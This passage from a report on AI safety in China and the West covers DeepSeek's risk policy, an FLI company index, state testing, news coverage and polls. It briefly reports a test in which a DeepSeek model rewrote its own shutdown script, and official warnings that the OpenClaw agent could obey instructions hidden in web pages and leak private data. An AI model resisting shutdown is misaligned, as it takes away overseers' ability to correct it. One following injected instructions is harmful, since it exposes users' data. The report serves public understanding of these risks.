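The comparison with rivals has some logic, because if a criminal can already download a model that writes good attack code, a weaker model adds little danger. But if every developer reasoned this way, each could go slightly further than the last, and the strongest open model at the time might be one of DeepSeek's own. The red lines are supposed to stop this at the upper tiers, but they rest on expert judgement rather than fixed numbers. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company will publish a statement with each model on the risks it evaluated and why it decided to go ahead, but it has not promised to publish its full analyses.

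The committee will have at least seven members from management, security, legal, product and other teams, and may invite outside experts. Some members will therefore judge products that their own teams want to release, although DeepSeek says it will keep its safety testers separate from the staff who manage releases.

About a week before the policy came out, Concordia AI published a test in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script for shutting it down. It did so in 40 per cent of runs without the company's filters and 12 per cent with them. The test probably did not cause the policy, since a week is a short time to write one, but the result is a good argument for testing without filters. Concordia AI also named DeepSeek, which shows that a Chinese organisation can publish an embarrassing result about a national champion.

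### An outside grade for both sides

Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's index, published in July 2026. The experts included Zeng Yi and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. They used evidence from before 3 June, so DeepSeek's new policy did not count. The table shows the overall grades and the grades in four of the six subjects.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
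|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | D+ |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | D- | F | C- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D- | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | D- |

The gap between the three leading laboratories and the other companies is larger than the gap between countries. The United States, China and Europe each have a company with a failing grade. Zhipu and Alibaba scored better than Meta on current harms, which fits China's emphasis on controlling what chatbots say and do today. xAI's grade also shows that a founder's speeches are a poor guide to a company's practice. Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade, but the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at his company.

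The index is independent of the companies, but the Institute campaigns against the race to superintelligence, and one of the graders leads Encode, the small group from which OpenAI demanded documents in 2025. OpenAI still came second. A bigger problem is that many indicators measure what a company publishes or signs, so a firm that tests carefully but says nothing will score badly. Only five of the nine companies answered the Institute's survey, and Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the five. Mistral complained to Axios that the approach penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls. That is a fair point about businesses that build such controls, but not about criminals who download a model, because they will not add any.

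The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for gradually abandoning their earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. The companies' safety documents contain little about this. Anthropic kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. But when interviewers pressed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about its possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system. He said the use had not crossed the company's red lines, because a person had made the final decision. American officials accuse leading Chinese AI companies of military ties, which Alibaba and Zhipu deny. Outsiders can learn little about military customers from either country's system cards.

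### Tests without names, and a statement with one

CAICT tested whether 15 Chinese coding models would help a hacker, but it left the models' names out of most of its July 2025 results. Nine of the models were Alibaba's, four were Zhipu's and two were DeepSeek's. CAICT rated only four of the 15 as "low" or "controllable" risk, so at least five of Alibaba's models must have been medium or high risk. The totals don't show who made the two high-risk models.

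In a report that Ding translated, CAICT also wrote that an unnamed Chinese model produced 200 per cent more harmful content when testers tried to trick it. CAICT did name DeepSeek's R1. Together with Ant Group, it found that 6 per cent of R1's written reasoning touched on sensitive categories, and it called this a new risk to content security.

CAICT may withhold the models' names to keep companies taking part. It invites companies to register their models for testing and gives them certificates afterwards, and a company that expected public embarrassment could stay away. Britain's AI Safety Institute made the same compromise in May 2024, when it published tests of five leading models and identified them only by colour. Its American counterpart named DeepSeek's models in a critical evaluation in September 2025, but those belonged to a foreign rival. According to Concordia AI, CAICT widened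 its tests in February 2026 to include more frontier risks, which makes it more important for users to know which models fail.

Western critics name companies freely. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* with a large group of scientists, lawyers and technology executives on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control, of quietly weakening its safety pledges, and of lobbying for rules that suit it. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed it within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

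The signatories agree on little else. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, wants to halt the development of superintelligence, while Guillaume Verdon, better known online as Beff Jezos, wants to speed up AI. Steven Pinker and the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl also signed. Some signatories have interests in the matter. Igor Babuschkin helped found xAI, an Anthropic competitor, and now runs another AI company, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has advised xAI. Unlike CAICT's anonymous tables, the statement contains no measurements. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, signed it four months after the institute ranked Anthropic first. The two judgements are compatible, since Anthropic's grade was only a C+.

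The statement did not stop the sale, which raised more than $81 billion and valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. Zhipu and MiniMax sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Chinese scientists do not seem to have organised a similar protest against either sale. Anyone who did would have had to consider the CAC, which in 2025 ran a campaign against online accounts it accused of maliciously damaging companies' reputations.

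### A DeepSeek engineer's blog post

Employees of Chinese AI companies can attack other AI companies by name if those companies are American. Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek engineer who expects AI to match his own work within a year, wrote on WeChat in mid-September 2026 that society was heading either for communism or for the world of the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, where a few companies own everything that matters. He compared Anthropic's possible control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, and admitted that the comparison was dramatic.

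Liu broke off for fear of the censors in the part about communism, just after saying that living standards would improve. He may have been partly joking. The censors left both the post and the remark about them alone, at least for the first few days. The post had more than 100,000 views within two days (박, 2026, *中 딥시크 개발자 "엔트로픽 AI 장악은 히틀러가 원폭 선점하는 격*). Chinese media, including the state-owned Yicai, covered it sympathetically. Irene Zhang reports that DeepSeek neither backed its engineer nor asked him to take the post down. The day after publishing it, Liu added that he had not set out to write about how unlikeable Anthropic was and that the views were only his own. It is unclear whether anyone asked him to add this.

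Five days before Liu's post, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, after a total of three years there and at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, that OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first", according to Fortune (2026). Liu gave almost the same reason for continuing his own work.

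The main difference is whom they blamed. Coxon criticised his own employers as he was leaving, and current Anthropic staff joined in, whereas Liu criticised his employer's foreign competitors and praised DeepSeek for giving its models away. Liu was probably sincere, but his post does not show what would happen to a DeepSeek engineer who wrote that DeepSeek was behaving recklessly. American employees who accuse their own companies of recklessness also risk dismissal or lawsuits, but many have now done so.

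### Whom do the warnings serve?

Most of the Chinese commenters on Liu's post thought Anthropic's warnings were alarmist or worse. Some Western critics see them as marketing. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, says Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to sell itself. In her view, the company concentrated on future catastrophes and neglected the harm that chatbots do now, through ordinary errors, for example.

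Warnings can help a company by impressing investors and by leading to strict rules. Such rules cost small companies more, relative to their size, than large ones, and rules against open weights would hurt Chinese companies most. An offer to pause can also commit a company to little. The Future of Life Institute points out that Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed a slowdown only if the main companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time.

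Irene Zhang thinks that Chinese analysts take this reasoning too far. In her view, they study American companies' balance sheets and look for a coordinated plan against China, so they miss how many people in the industry sincerely believe what they say. At a conference in Seoul, she told a Chinese acquaintance who works closely with AI researchers that Amodei thinks democracies should lead in any technology that could multiply a country's power. The acquaintance found this explanation, with no hidden motive behind it, almost too simple to believe.

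But a sincere belief can also be profitable. Coxon says Anthropic's staff race to build AI because they think no rival would be as careful. People who believe this can warn about AI and build it faster without feeling any contradiction, and evidence from inside the company is unlikely to change their minds.

A better defence is that some of the companies' caution has cost them money. Anthropic gave up general sales of Mythos, and when it released a safer successor in June 2026, within days the US Commerce Department ordered that model suspended, citing national security. A company that only wanted to advertise would hardly want to persuade the government that its product was too dangerous to sell. In November OpenAI said it had paused training an internal model to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, according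 to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026). These delays are better evidence of sincerity than speeches are, although outsiders cannot check whether other problems contributed to them, and two months is not long.

Chinese companies' reassurances deserve the same suspicion as American companies' warnings. DeepSeek correctly argues that open weights help researchers and let outsiders inspect its models, but free downloads have also won it users worldwide. Its new policy could soon put that advantage at risk. If one of its models reaches the L3 tier and the ethics committee finds the margin of safety too small, DeepSeek will have to withhold the weights while its competitors release theirs.

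## How do news media cover the risks of AI?

North American newspapers draw a warning from AI stories more often than English-language newspapers in China, India and the Middle East do. Journalists writing in Chinese have published harsh investigations of AI, but almost all concern private companies. Chinese state bodies also issue warnings, which can reach a very large audience.

### Warnings and success stories in English

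In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) compared the lessons about AI in news articles. They downloaded 48,201 articles that mentioned AI, published by 12 English-language outlets between January 2022 and September 2024, and kept the 8,924 that were really about AI. They also kept 4,000 of the rejected articles for comparison.

Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, then wrote the moral of each article in one sentence and reduced it to two or three keywords. Human readers checked the keywords for 100 articles and found 96 per cent of GPT-4o's and 82 per cent of Gemini's at least moderately relevant. Words such as "skepticism", "exploitation" and "greed" were typical of North America, while "development", "prosperity" and "cooperation" were more common elsewhere. The share of cautionary morals was 15.1 percentage points higher in North America than in the other regions.

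Piper and Pearman concluded that most of the caution in North American AI coverage reflects a general tendency of North American news to be negative, rather than a particular worry about AI. They had the models rate each article as negative, neutral or positive, and estimated that 33.1 per cent of North American AI articles were negative, against 12.8 to 14.7 per cent in the other regions. The North American comparison articles were negative even more often, at 40.8 per cent, against 14.9 to 24.5 per cent elsewhere. When Piper and Pearman compared AI articles with the same rating, the gap in cautionary morals shrank from 15.1 points to 5.0.

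The question put to the models makes this conclusion weaker than it looks. The instructions in the paper's appendix asked whether the article represented AI positively or negatively, not whether the article was negative in general. An article that presents AI as bad will usually have a cautionary moral, so taking the portrayal of AI into account is bound to shrink the differences in cautionary morals. The search for "AI" also turned up articles about Air India, and it is unclear how a model should answer the question for those.

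The 5.0 points are also an average over three very different regions. The odds in this table, worked out from the regression results in the appendix, compare each region with North America. (The odds are the chance that an article has a cautionary moral divided by the chance that it has none.)

| Region | Outlets | Articles about AI | Odds of a cautionary moral | Odds among articles with the same rating |
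|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | South China Morning Post, China Daily | 1,686 | 54% lower | 35% lower |
| India | Times of India, Hindustan Times, The Hindu | 3,167 | 48% lower | 21% lower |
| Middle East | The National, Gulf News, Al Jazeera English | 1,239 | 36% lower | 2% lower |
| North America | Wall Street Journal, New York Times, Washington Post, Globe and Mail | 2,832 | Baseline | Baseline |

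The difference from the Middle East almost disappears, but much of the difference from China remains. The true difference from China may be larger, because Piper and Pearman counted "security", "safety", "trust" and "responsibility" as cautionary keywords. An article praising the Chinese government for keeping AI safe and reliable could count as a warning.

Few people in mainland China get their news from either of the two Chinese outlets, which is a bigger problem for a comparison with China. The South China Morning Post, which supplied 58 per cent of the Chinese articles, is a Hong Kong newspaper for local and foreign readers. It belongs to Alibaba, which develops AI. China Daily is a state newspaper written largely for foreigners. In its English videos, the state's international broadcaster, CGTN, has also mixed pride in Chinese AI with some discussion of lost jobs and data privacy. Coverage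 in such outlets is good evidence of how China presents its AI to the world, but not of what Chinese citizens read.

The North American outlets have interests in AI too. The Wall Street Journal's owner agreed in 2024 to license the paper's articles to OpenAI, the New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023, and the Washington Post belongs to Jeff Bezos, whose company Amazon has invested in Anthropic.

### European and American coverage

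Piper and Pearman included no European outlets. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covered both Europe and North America. Its sample was 16,312 articles that mentioned a harm, drawn from 27 countries. Threats to human existence came up in 9.0 per cent of the European articles and 6.7 per cent of the North American ones. Dangerous or abusive content, such as sexual deepfakes, came up in 11.5 and 7.6 per cent respectively. The two continents differed by less than two percentage points on more common subjects, including jobs, elections, privacy and discrimination.

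These differences are small given how often the method makes mistakes. In a test, GPT-4o put about one harm in seven into a plainly wrong category. The researchers also used only freely available English articles, so "Europe" leaves out nearly everything Germans or Italians read in their own languages.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a second study by the same researchers, analysed the United States and Britain separately and used a more accurate classification. Among articles that mentioned a harm, 38.0 per cent of British ones and 31.1 per cent of American ones covered deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and disinformation. Coverage of economic and environmental harm was almost the same in both countries.

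The differences inside the United States were larger. Outlets that a media-rating website places on the right mentioned misuse in 43.1 per cent of their articles and economic or environmental harm in 25.7 per cent. For outlets on the left, both figures were between 36 and 37 per cent. The two sides also wrote about different victims of discrimination. Right-wing outlets complained that Google's Gemini drew America's founding fathers as people of colour and that chatbots were biased against conservatives. Left-wing outlets reported that police had wrongly arrested a woman who was eight months pregnant because facial recognition had matched her face to a carjacker's. There were only a few hundred articles from right-wing outlets, but the gaps are wide enough to take seriously. An average for American coverage therefore obscures differences in which harms outlets report and whom they blame.

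News media can cover AI more without becoming more independent of the industry. In 2018 J. Scott Brennen and colleagues at Oxford University's Reuters Institute found that nearly 60 per cent of British news articles on AI were about companies' products, announcements and projects.

### What Chinese journalists investigate

Studies of Chinese-language news give a better idea of what people in China read, but they are smaller or older. *Contested Chinese Dreams of AI?* (Zeng, Chan and Schäfer, 2020) examined 140,000 articles about AI from 2015 to 2018. It found similar coverage on WeChat and People's Daily's website, although the researchers had expected more dissent on WeChat. Government agencies and technology companies dominated both, and the articles praised AI's economic promise with little critical debate.

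Chinese journalists have since become harsher about companies. *Scrutinizing Algorithms* (Ji, Kuai and Zamith, 2024) analysed 23 widely read investigations that appeared on WeChat between January 2019 and May 2023. Sixth Tone's *How Does Chinese Media Write About AI?*, written by one of the three researchers, describes several of them. The magazine Vista View reported that dating apps were training people to click on the "right" profiles instead of following their feelings. "My Boss Isn't Human" covered systems that monitor factory and office workers and make decisions about them. People magazine reported on food delivery riders who risked their lives to meet deadlines set by an algorithm.

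State media also cover possible unfair pricing by algorithms. A reporter for Half Moon Talk, a magazine from the state news agency Xinhua, used iPhones and Android phones to order taxis through the Didi app from the same place at the same time. The iPhones showed a higher price in five of twelve tests, but the difference was often less than half a yuan, which is weak evidence of serious unfairness. This was the only one of the 23 reports that tried to test an algorithm directly.

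The other journalists relied on interviews, documents and academic experts. Most of the engineers approached for the delivery report refused to talk, citing company secrets. But one strength of this method is that the reports gave a lot of room to riders and other ordinary people. Ji and colleagues contrast this with American and German coverage of large technology companies, which relied more on executives, politicians and regulators.

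The 23 investigations barely covered the government's own use of AI. Several presented officials as protectors and new regulations as the solution, without covering how officials had written the rules or what harm those rules might do. Some of the best-known Western investigations targeted public bodies. In 2016 the American newsroom ProPublica reported that software used to predict whether defendants would reoffend was biased against Black people. Journalists also helped expose the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority, partly using an algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud.

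Ji and colleagues could only collect articles that were still online when they searched, so their sample would miss any report on police use of facial recognition that censors had already deleted. The absence of such reports could come from deletion as well as from reporters avoiding the subject. The researchers also deliberately chose investigative reports, so their study can't be used to estimate what share of Chinese AI news is critical.

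### "Positive energy" and other pressures

Besides censoring coverage and giving editors orders about particular stories, officials tell journalists what tone to take. "Positive energy" (正能量) is the Party's name for uplifting content that strengthens confidence in the country and its leaders. *AI for Human Propaganda* (2026), an article in the China Media Project's newsletter Lingua Sinica, dates the official demand for it to 2013, when Xi Jinping was cracking down on independent commentators with large followings. That year an internal Party directive, Document 9, rejected "the West's idea of journalism" as a way of undermining the Party's control of the media. The Party's claim to guide public opinion is older, and became explicit policy after the army crushed the Tiananmen protests in 1989.

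In its 2017 national AI development plan, China's State Council told the media to publicise progress in AI so that the whole of society would support its development.

Kuai (2025), in *Navigating the AI Hype*, asked 18 Chinese journalists how they cover AI. Fifteen worked for national, provincial or municipal media, two for private outlets and one freelance. Most said their reporting was balanced. But a municipal newspaper reporter said that "the news media doesn't tell lies; rather, it selectively tells the truth", and thought this served the country. A provincial television reporter said that scholars who raise a worry about AI should also propose a solution. This rule makes it hard for journalists to report a danger that nobody knows how to fix.

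This could especially affect coverage of extreme risks. A journalist at a national broadcaster's digital service told Kuai that experts at AI forums disagree about whether AI is already a threat. When reporters cannot tell who is right, they may leave out some views, especially any that seem too radical. A Chinese reader who saw only the calmer views might conclude that Chinese scientists were not worried. Western editors also leave out claims they consider wild.

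Journalists in China face commercial pressure as well as pressure from the state. A reporter at a private technology outlet said that when a negative story appears, the company's public relations staff immediately contact the journalist and try to get it withdrawn. Some technology companies have also invested in the media that cover them, so this reporter would ask a supervisor before using inside information about a large technology company. Reporters also have to produce so many articles that they often lack time to investigate. Western journalists will recognise much of this, though a reporter at China's English-language state television thought that American and European outlets put far more money into investigations.

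Commercial media still do some of this work. About half of the 23 investigations came from newer outlets that started on social media. The business magazine Caixin has more experience than most with long investigations of companies and corruption, but in 2021 the CAC removed it from the list of sources whose news other websites may republish. Caixin can still publish a critical report on an AI company, but fewer people are likely to see it.

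It is hard to know how Chinese journalists see these limits. For *Negotiating AI(s) futures*, Richter, Katzenbach and Zeng (2025) interviewed 40 people who work on AI or report on it in the United States, Germany and China. Seven were from American or German media. Chinese journalists gave the researchers some advice but declined to be interviewed, which the researchers attribute to the risk of sharing views with foreigners while working for mostly state-owned media. Kuai's interviewees did talk, on condition of anonymity, and one wished for more reports that "highlight potential dangers".

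Officials now want to use AI itself to produce positive energy. In March 2026 the CAC helped organise a forum on the subject in Zhengzhou. The day after it closed, a commentary on People's Daily's website suggested that AI could add warmth to positive messages. Lingua Sinica found no sign of concern there about what AI might do to readers' trust. Some of Kuai's journalists, however, complained that chatbots invented facts convincingly and said they had to check everything.

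Ordinary internet users conform less than the media do. In *Affective counterpublics under constraint*, Bei Zhang (2025) analysed 20,037 Weibo posts on AI ethics from August 2023 to January 2025. Institutions mostly wrote about following the rules, while ordinary users expressed a wide range of emotions and often used satire.

### How to raise a lobster safely

The Chinese state still spreads some alarming news about AI despite its emphasis on "positive energy". In early 2026 many people in China installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can read a user's files and messages and carry out tasks on the computer. Chinese users called running it "raising a lobster", after its mascot.

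Concordia AI describes how official warnings about the AI agent OpenClaw multiplied. On 5 February the industry ministry's database of software flaws listed fairly high security risks in some versions. In mid-March CNCERT, the national computer emergency team, warned that the agent might misunderstand its user, install a malicious plug-in, or obey instructions that an attacker had hidden in a web page and hand over private data. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which added that people could use OpenClaw to spread false information.

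The warnings reached far more people than technical notices normally do. The manual's title became a topic on the social network Xiaohongshu with over a million views, and WeChat users forwarded a People's Daily report on CNCERT's warning more than 100,000 times. CNCERT then published separate advice for ordinary users, companies, cloud providers and developers. TC260 drafted a guide covering the agent from installation to removal.

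Readers learned about real dangers, including prompt injection (the hidden instructions in web pages), which Western security researchers also consider a serious weakness of AI agents. The warnings fit the rule that Kuai's interviewees described, because each came with advice from an official body. They also embarrassed nobody in the government or at a leading Chinese AI company, since an Austrian programmer created OpenClaw.

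Chinese agents have weaknesses too. In the first quarter of 2026 CAICT tested agents that run on users' own devices and found that many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. CAICT usually withholds product names, so a journalist who wanted to warn readers about a particular Chinese agent, as People's Daily did about OpenClaw, would have had to find out independently which agents had failed.

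## Does the public in China worry less about AI?

People in China worry somewhat less about AI than people in Western countries do, and they expect much more good from it. Most still report concerns, and large majorities want rules for AI. Some may not tell pollsters everything they think, because the Chinese state promotes AI, regulates it and uses it to watch people, but it is unclear how many.

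### What people tell pollsters

The most quoted figures come from a University of Melbourne study of 47 countries, funded by KPMG, a firm that sells advice on AI. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) questioned 48,340 people online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, about 1,000 in each country. They asked how the benefits of AI compared with the risks "for you personally". They asked some people about AI in general and others about generative AI, medical AI or AI that employers use to manage staff. Everyone also answered four questions on whether existing laws and safeguards were good enough.

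| Country | Benefits outweigh risks | Laws and safeguards are adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 74% | 70% |
| China | 69% | 69% |
| India | 55% | 73% |
| United Kingdom | 37% | 33% |
| Germany | 37% | 33% |
| United States | 35% | 29% |
| France | 33% | 32% |

Few of the remaining Chinese respondents were hostile to AI. A separate sheet on China, the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), reports that only 10 per cent thought the risks were greater than the benefits. But the question was about the benefits and risks to respondents personally. Someone who saves two hours a week with a chatbot can truthfully answer that the benefits are greater and still fear that AI will put a cousin out of work or escape human control.

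Other polls show a similar gap. In a 2022 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 78 per cent of respondents in China agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, against 35 per cent in the United States. Zilan Qian, in the magazine Asterisk, gives newer figures of more than 85 per cent in China and less than 45 per cent in the United States. According to Semafor's *China’s trust of AI is higher than the US’* (2025), the public relations firm Edelman found that 54 per cent of people in China embraced greater use of AI, against 17 per cent in the United States.

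Europeans have become more optimistic too, at least in the Ipsos polls. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows that between 2022 and 2025 agreement rose by 12 percentage points in Germany, 10 in France, 9 in China and 5 in Great Britain. But in 17 countries that the Melbourne team surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share who thought the benefits were greater fell from 50 to 41 per cent. The two polls covered different countries and asked different questions, so neither reliably shows whether the gap between China and the West is growing.

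Some good polls cannot be used for this comparison. Pew Research Center reports that no more than three in ten adults were mainly excited about AI in any country it surveyed, but the survey did not include China.

### People can be hopeful and worried at once

The Melbourne survey also asked how concerned people were about 13 possible harms, from hacking to job losses. In China 67 per cent were at least moderately concerned, the lowest figure of the 47 countries. The average for rich countries was 12 points higher, at 79 per cent. On the balance of benefits and risks, China was 31 points above the rich countries, so most of the difference is in how much good people expect. In nearly every country people worried most about hacking or about losing contact with other humans, but in China job loss ranked first or joint first.

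Smaller studies have found similar results. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 comparison in which Chinese participants accepted AI more readily than Germans but were no less afraid of it. In the paper's own study, 52 people in Germany and 60 in China rated short descriptions of what AI might do in the next decade. The Germans were more cautious overall. But when judging whether a development was good or bad, the Chinese participants gave its risks about as much weight as its benefits, while the Germans gave the benefits about twice as much weight as the risks. The samples were small and made up of people who were easy to reach, so this is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that the Chinese participants were ignoring the risks.

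*Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026) uses the best Chinese survey, for which the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state institution, organised face-to-face interviews in people's homes across 31 provinces between October 2024 and February 2025. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the benefits of AI at 4.97 on average and the risks at 4.50. They liked the idea of household robots (5.66) much better than that of virtual companions (3.96). Those who saw more risk also tended to be more willing to accept AI, but the link was weak. The paper calls this combination "vigilant trust". Its explanation is that people who are open to AI pay more attention to it, and so notice more of its uses and dangers.

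Home visits reach people whom online polls miss, but many of them were excluded from the analysis. The averages for benefits and risks are based on only 6,617 of the 10,294 valid interviews, because the researchers left out everyone who answered "do not know" to a key question. Of those who remained, 89.5 per cent had at least finished high school, a far higher share than among Chinese adults in general. The averages therefore describe fairly well-educated people who already had an opinion. Headlines about Chinese optimism omit the more than one third of respondents who had no opinion on at least one key question.

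### A pause or rules?

Survey questions about policy show more clearly what worried people want. After the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, Zeng Yi's Center for Long-term AI asked people in China about the idea. Only 27.4 per cent supported a pause for models more powerful than GPT-4, and another 5.65 per cent wanted to pause all research on large models. But 90.81 per cent wanted a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in services to society.

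China Brief's *Survey*, published in 2024 by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, gives these figures without the number of people who took part. The article mainly reports its own survey, which 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities answered in April 2024. That survey copied questions from American polls where possible, and the table compares the answers.

| Question | Chinese students, 2024 | American adults, 2022–2023 |
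|---|---|---|
| Supports a six-month pause | 35% | 51–61%, depending on the poll |
| Wants government to regulate AI | 85% | 55–82%, depending on the poll |
| Worries little or not at all about AI in daily life | 49% | 72% |
| Thinks AI could threaten humanity's survival | 17% | 44% called extinction by AI at least somewhat likely |

The students were much less afraid of extinction than the Americans, but less relaxed about daily life. Elite students in Beijing are a poor match for ordinary American adults, and the last question was worded differently for the two groups, so only the large gaps are worth considering. Still, as in the answers that Zeng's centre collected, a large majority of the students wanted AI developers to follow rules and a minority wanted them to stop.

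The government also wants rules, so it was safe for the students to say they did. Their answers about particular risks are harder to dismiss as caution. When they ranked the dangers of AI, 27 per cent put surveillance or loss of privacy first, more than chose any other danger. They had some reason to be careful, because they had given their WeChat IDs to collect a payment of between 3 and 20 yuan. But the question did not specify who was doing the surveillance, and a student could have been thinking of a shopping app rather than the government.

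### What people write online

Social media posts show what people say about AI without being prompted by a pollster. Mao and Shi-Kupfer, whose study predates ChatGPT, found that Chinese users' concerns differed by platform. Most authors on WeChat's public accounts were academics, journalists or people in the industry. They wrote mainly about responsibility, privacy and bias, and paid less attention to AI's effect on labour than to any other field. On Zhihu, where most authors were members of the public or individual IT workers, labour was the most discussed field. Zhihu users also worried more about inequality, people losing their autonomy and the future of humanity, partly under the influence of American science fiction.

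The WeChat authors looked more to governments for remedies, while the Zhihu users looked more to individual responsibility and had less faith in companies regulating themselves. Mao and Shi-Kupfer concluded that the anxiety in these posts contradicts the common view of the Chinese public as unusually positive about technology. The posts show that this anxiety exists, but not how common it is, because people who write about AI ethics are likely to be worried.

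The same problem affects the largest recent study. In *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026) started with 595,403 Weibo posts from January 2023 to the beginning of September 2024. They used software to pick out posts about AI's effects on society, then had a DeepSeek model label each one by subject and attitude. About 151,000 posts received a usable label for attitude. Of these, 62.2 per cent of posts on long-term and existential risk were negative, compared with 83.0 per cent on misinformation and deepfakes, 67.6 per cent on fairness and 63.8 per cent on privacy.

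The 62 per cent is a share of the posts about extinction, not of Weibo users. People usually bring up the subject because it worries them, so it is almost surprising that more than a third of these posts were neutral or positive. How often people raise a subject is more informative. Work and productivity came up in 37 per cent of the posts about society, mostly in a neutral tone, and misinformation in 13 per cent. Lai and colleagues do not list existential risk among the leading subjects. The attitude labels are also imperfect, since the model's labels matched those of human readers in 80 per cent of a test sample.

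Weibo users did not become gloomier during these 20 months. After Lai and colleagues adjusted for changes in topic, the negative share rose by only 0.3 percentage points, well within the margin of error. Discussion shifted from work towards education and emotional attachment to chatbots.

Few studies compare posts on Chinese and Western platforms. *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) analysed about a million posts on Weibo and Twitter from 2017 to 2023. Chinese users generally wrote positively about voice assistants, chatbots and talking robots and saw them as fun, while Americans saw them more as tools and had mixed feelings. This fits the surveys, but most of the period was before ChatGPT, and attitudes to these products are weak evidence about fear of superintelligence. A comparison of what Chinese and American users write about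 the dangers of AI would be more useful, although it would have to account for posts that censors had removed.

### How many people hide their opinions?

Preference falsification occurs when people give a pollster a safe opinion instead of their own. A list experiment can estimate how common this is without revealing what any one person thinks.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how many people object to facial recognition by the police. She divides 1,000 people at random into two groups of 500. One group sees three harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle". The other sees the same three and a fourth, "I object to facial recognition by the police". Each person reports how many of the statements are true of them, but not which ones. If the average is 1.6 in the first group and 2.0 in the second, the fourth statement added 0.4 per person, so about 40 per cent of people object. If only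 15 per cent say they object when she asks them directly, about 25 per cent are hiding their opinion.

This protection makes the estimate less precise. In the example, the true share could easily be 12 points higher or lower than 40 per cent, because differences in who owns a bicycle add noise to the result. The protection is also incomplete, since anyone who answers "four" reveals their answer to every item.

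Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used list experiments to study support for the Communist Party in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024). When asked directly, more than 90 per cent of people expressed support. In the list experiments, support fell to between 50 and 70 per cent. The researchers regard this as an upper limit, because some people may not have trusted the method enough to be honest.

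However, careless answers could push the estimate too low. People who pick a number at random will average half a point more when the list has four statements instead of three, so they are counted as if half of them supported the Party. People who always answer "two" are counted as if none of them did. If real support were 90 per cent, the estimate would fall to about 70 per cent if roughly one person in five always gave the same number, and to 50 per cent only if more than two in five did. Carelessness might therefore explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

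They asked about the Party, not about AI, and nobody seems to have published a list experiment on AI in China. Their result still allows a rough check of the 69 per cent in the Melbourne survey. If people hid doubts about AI as often as they seem to hide doubts about the Party, that figure would fall by 20 to 40 points, to between 29 and 49 per cent. At the lower end, the gap with the United States would disappear.

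Fear of the government probably distorts people's answers about AI less than their answers about the Party. Telling a pollster that a chatbot is more trouble than it is worth is much safer than rejecting the Party, and people in China complain openly about fraud and job losses. Answers about laws and safeguards deserve more suspicion, because calling them inadequate means criticising the government. Answers that people give at home to an interviewer from a state academy also deserve more suspicion.

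Some survey answers may be honest but mean less than they seem to. Lianjiang Li (2025), in *Political Trust in China*, argues that when Chinese citizens say they trust the government, they are expressing a hope that accommodates power. They cannot withdraw their trust at an election, so it does not constrain the government. A person who tells a pollster that China's AI rules are adequate may likewise mean that officials will deal with the matter and that there is no point in thinking otherwise.

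### Control or consent?

Yaqiu Wang starts from the same 69 and 35 per cent figures but warns against taking Chinese acceptance of AI at face value. She grants that many users are pragmatic and will use a tool if it is cheap and works, but she attributes the quiet debate to control rather than consent. Besides censorship and the lack of independent campaign groups, she points to surveillance, which makes opposition to it harder to organise. People who want to campaign against facial recognition have to find one another, talk and meet, and the cameras and software they object to help the police see them doing so.

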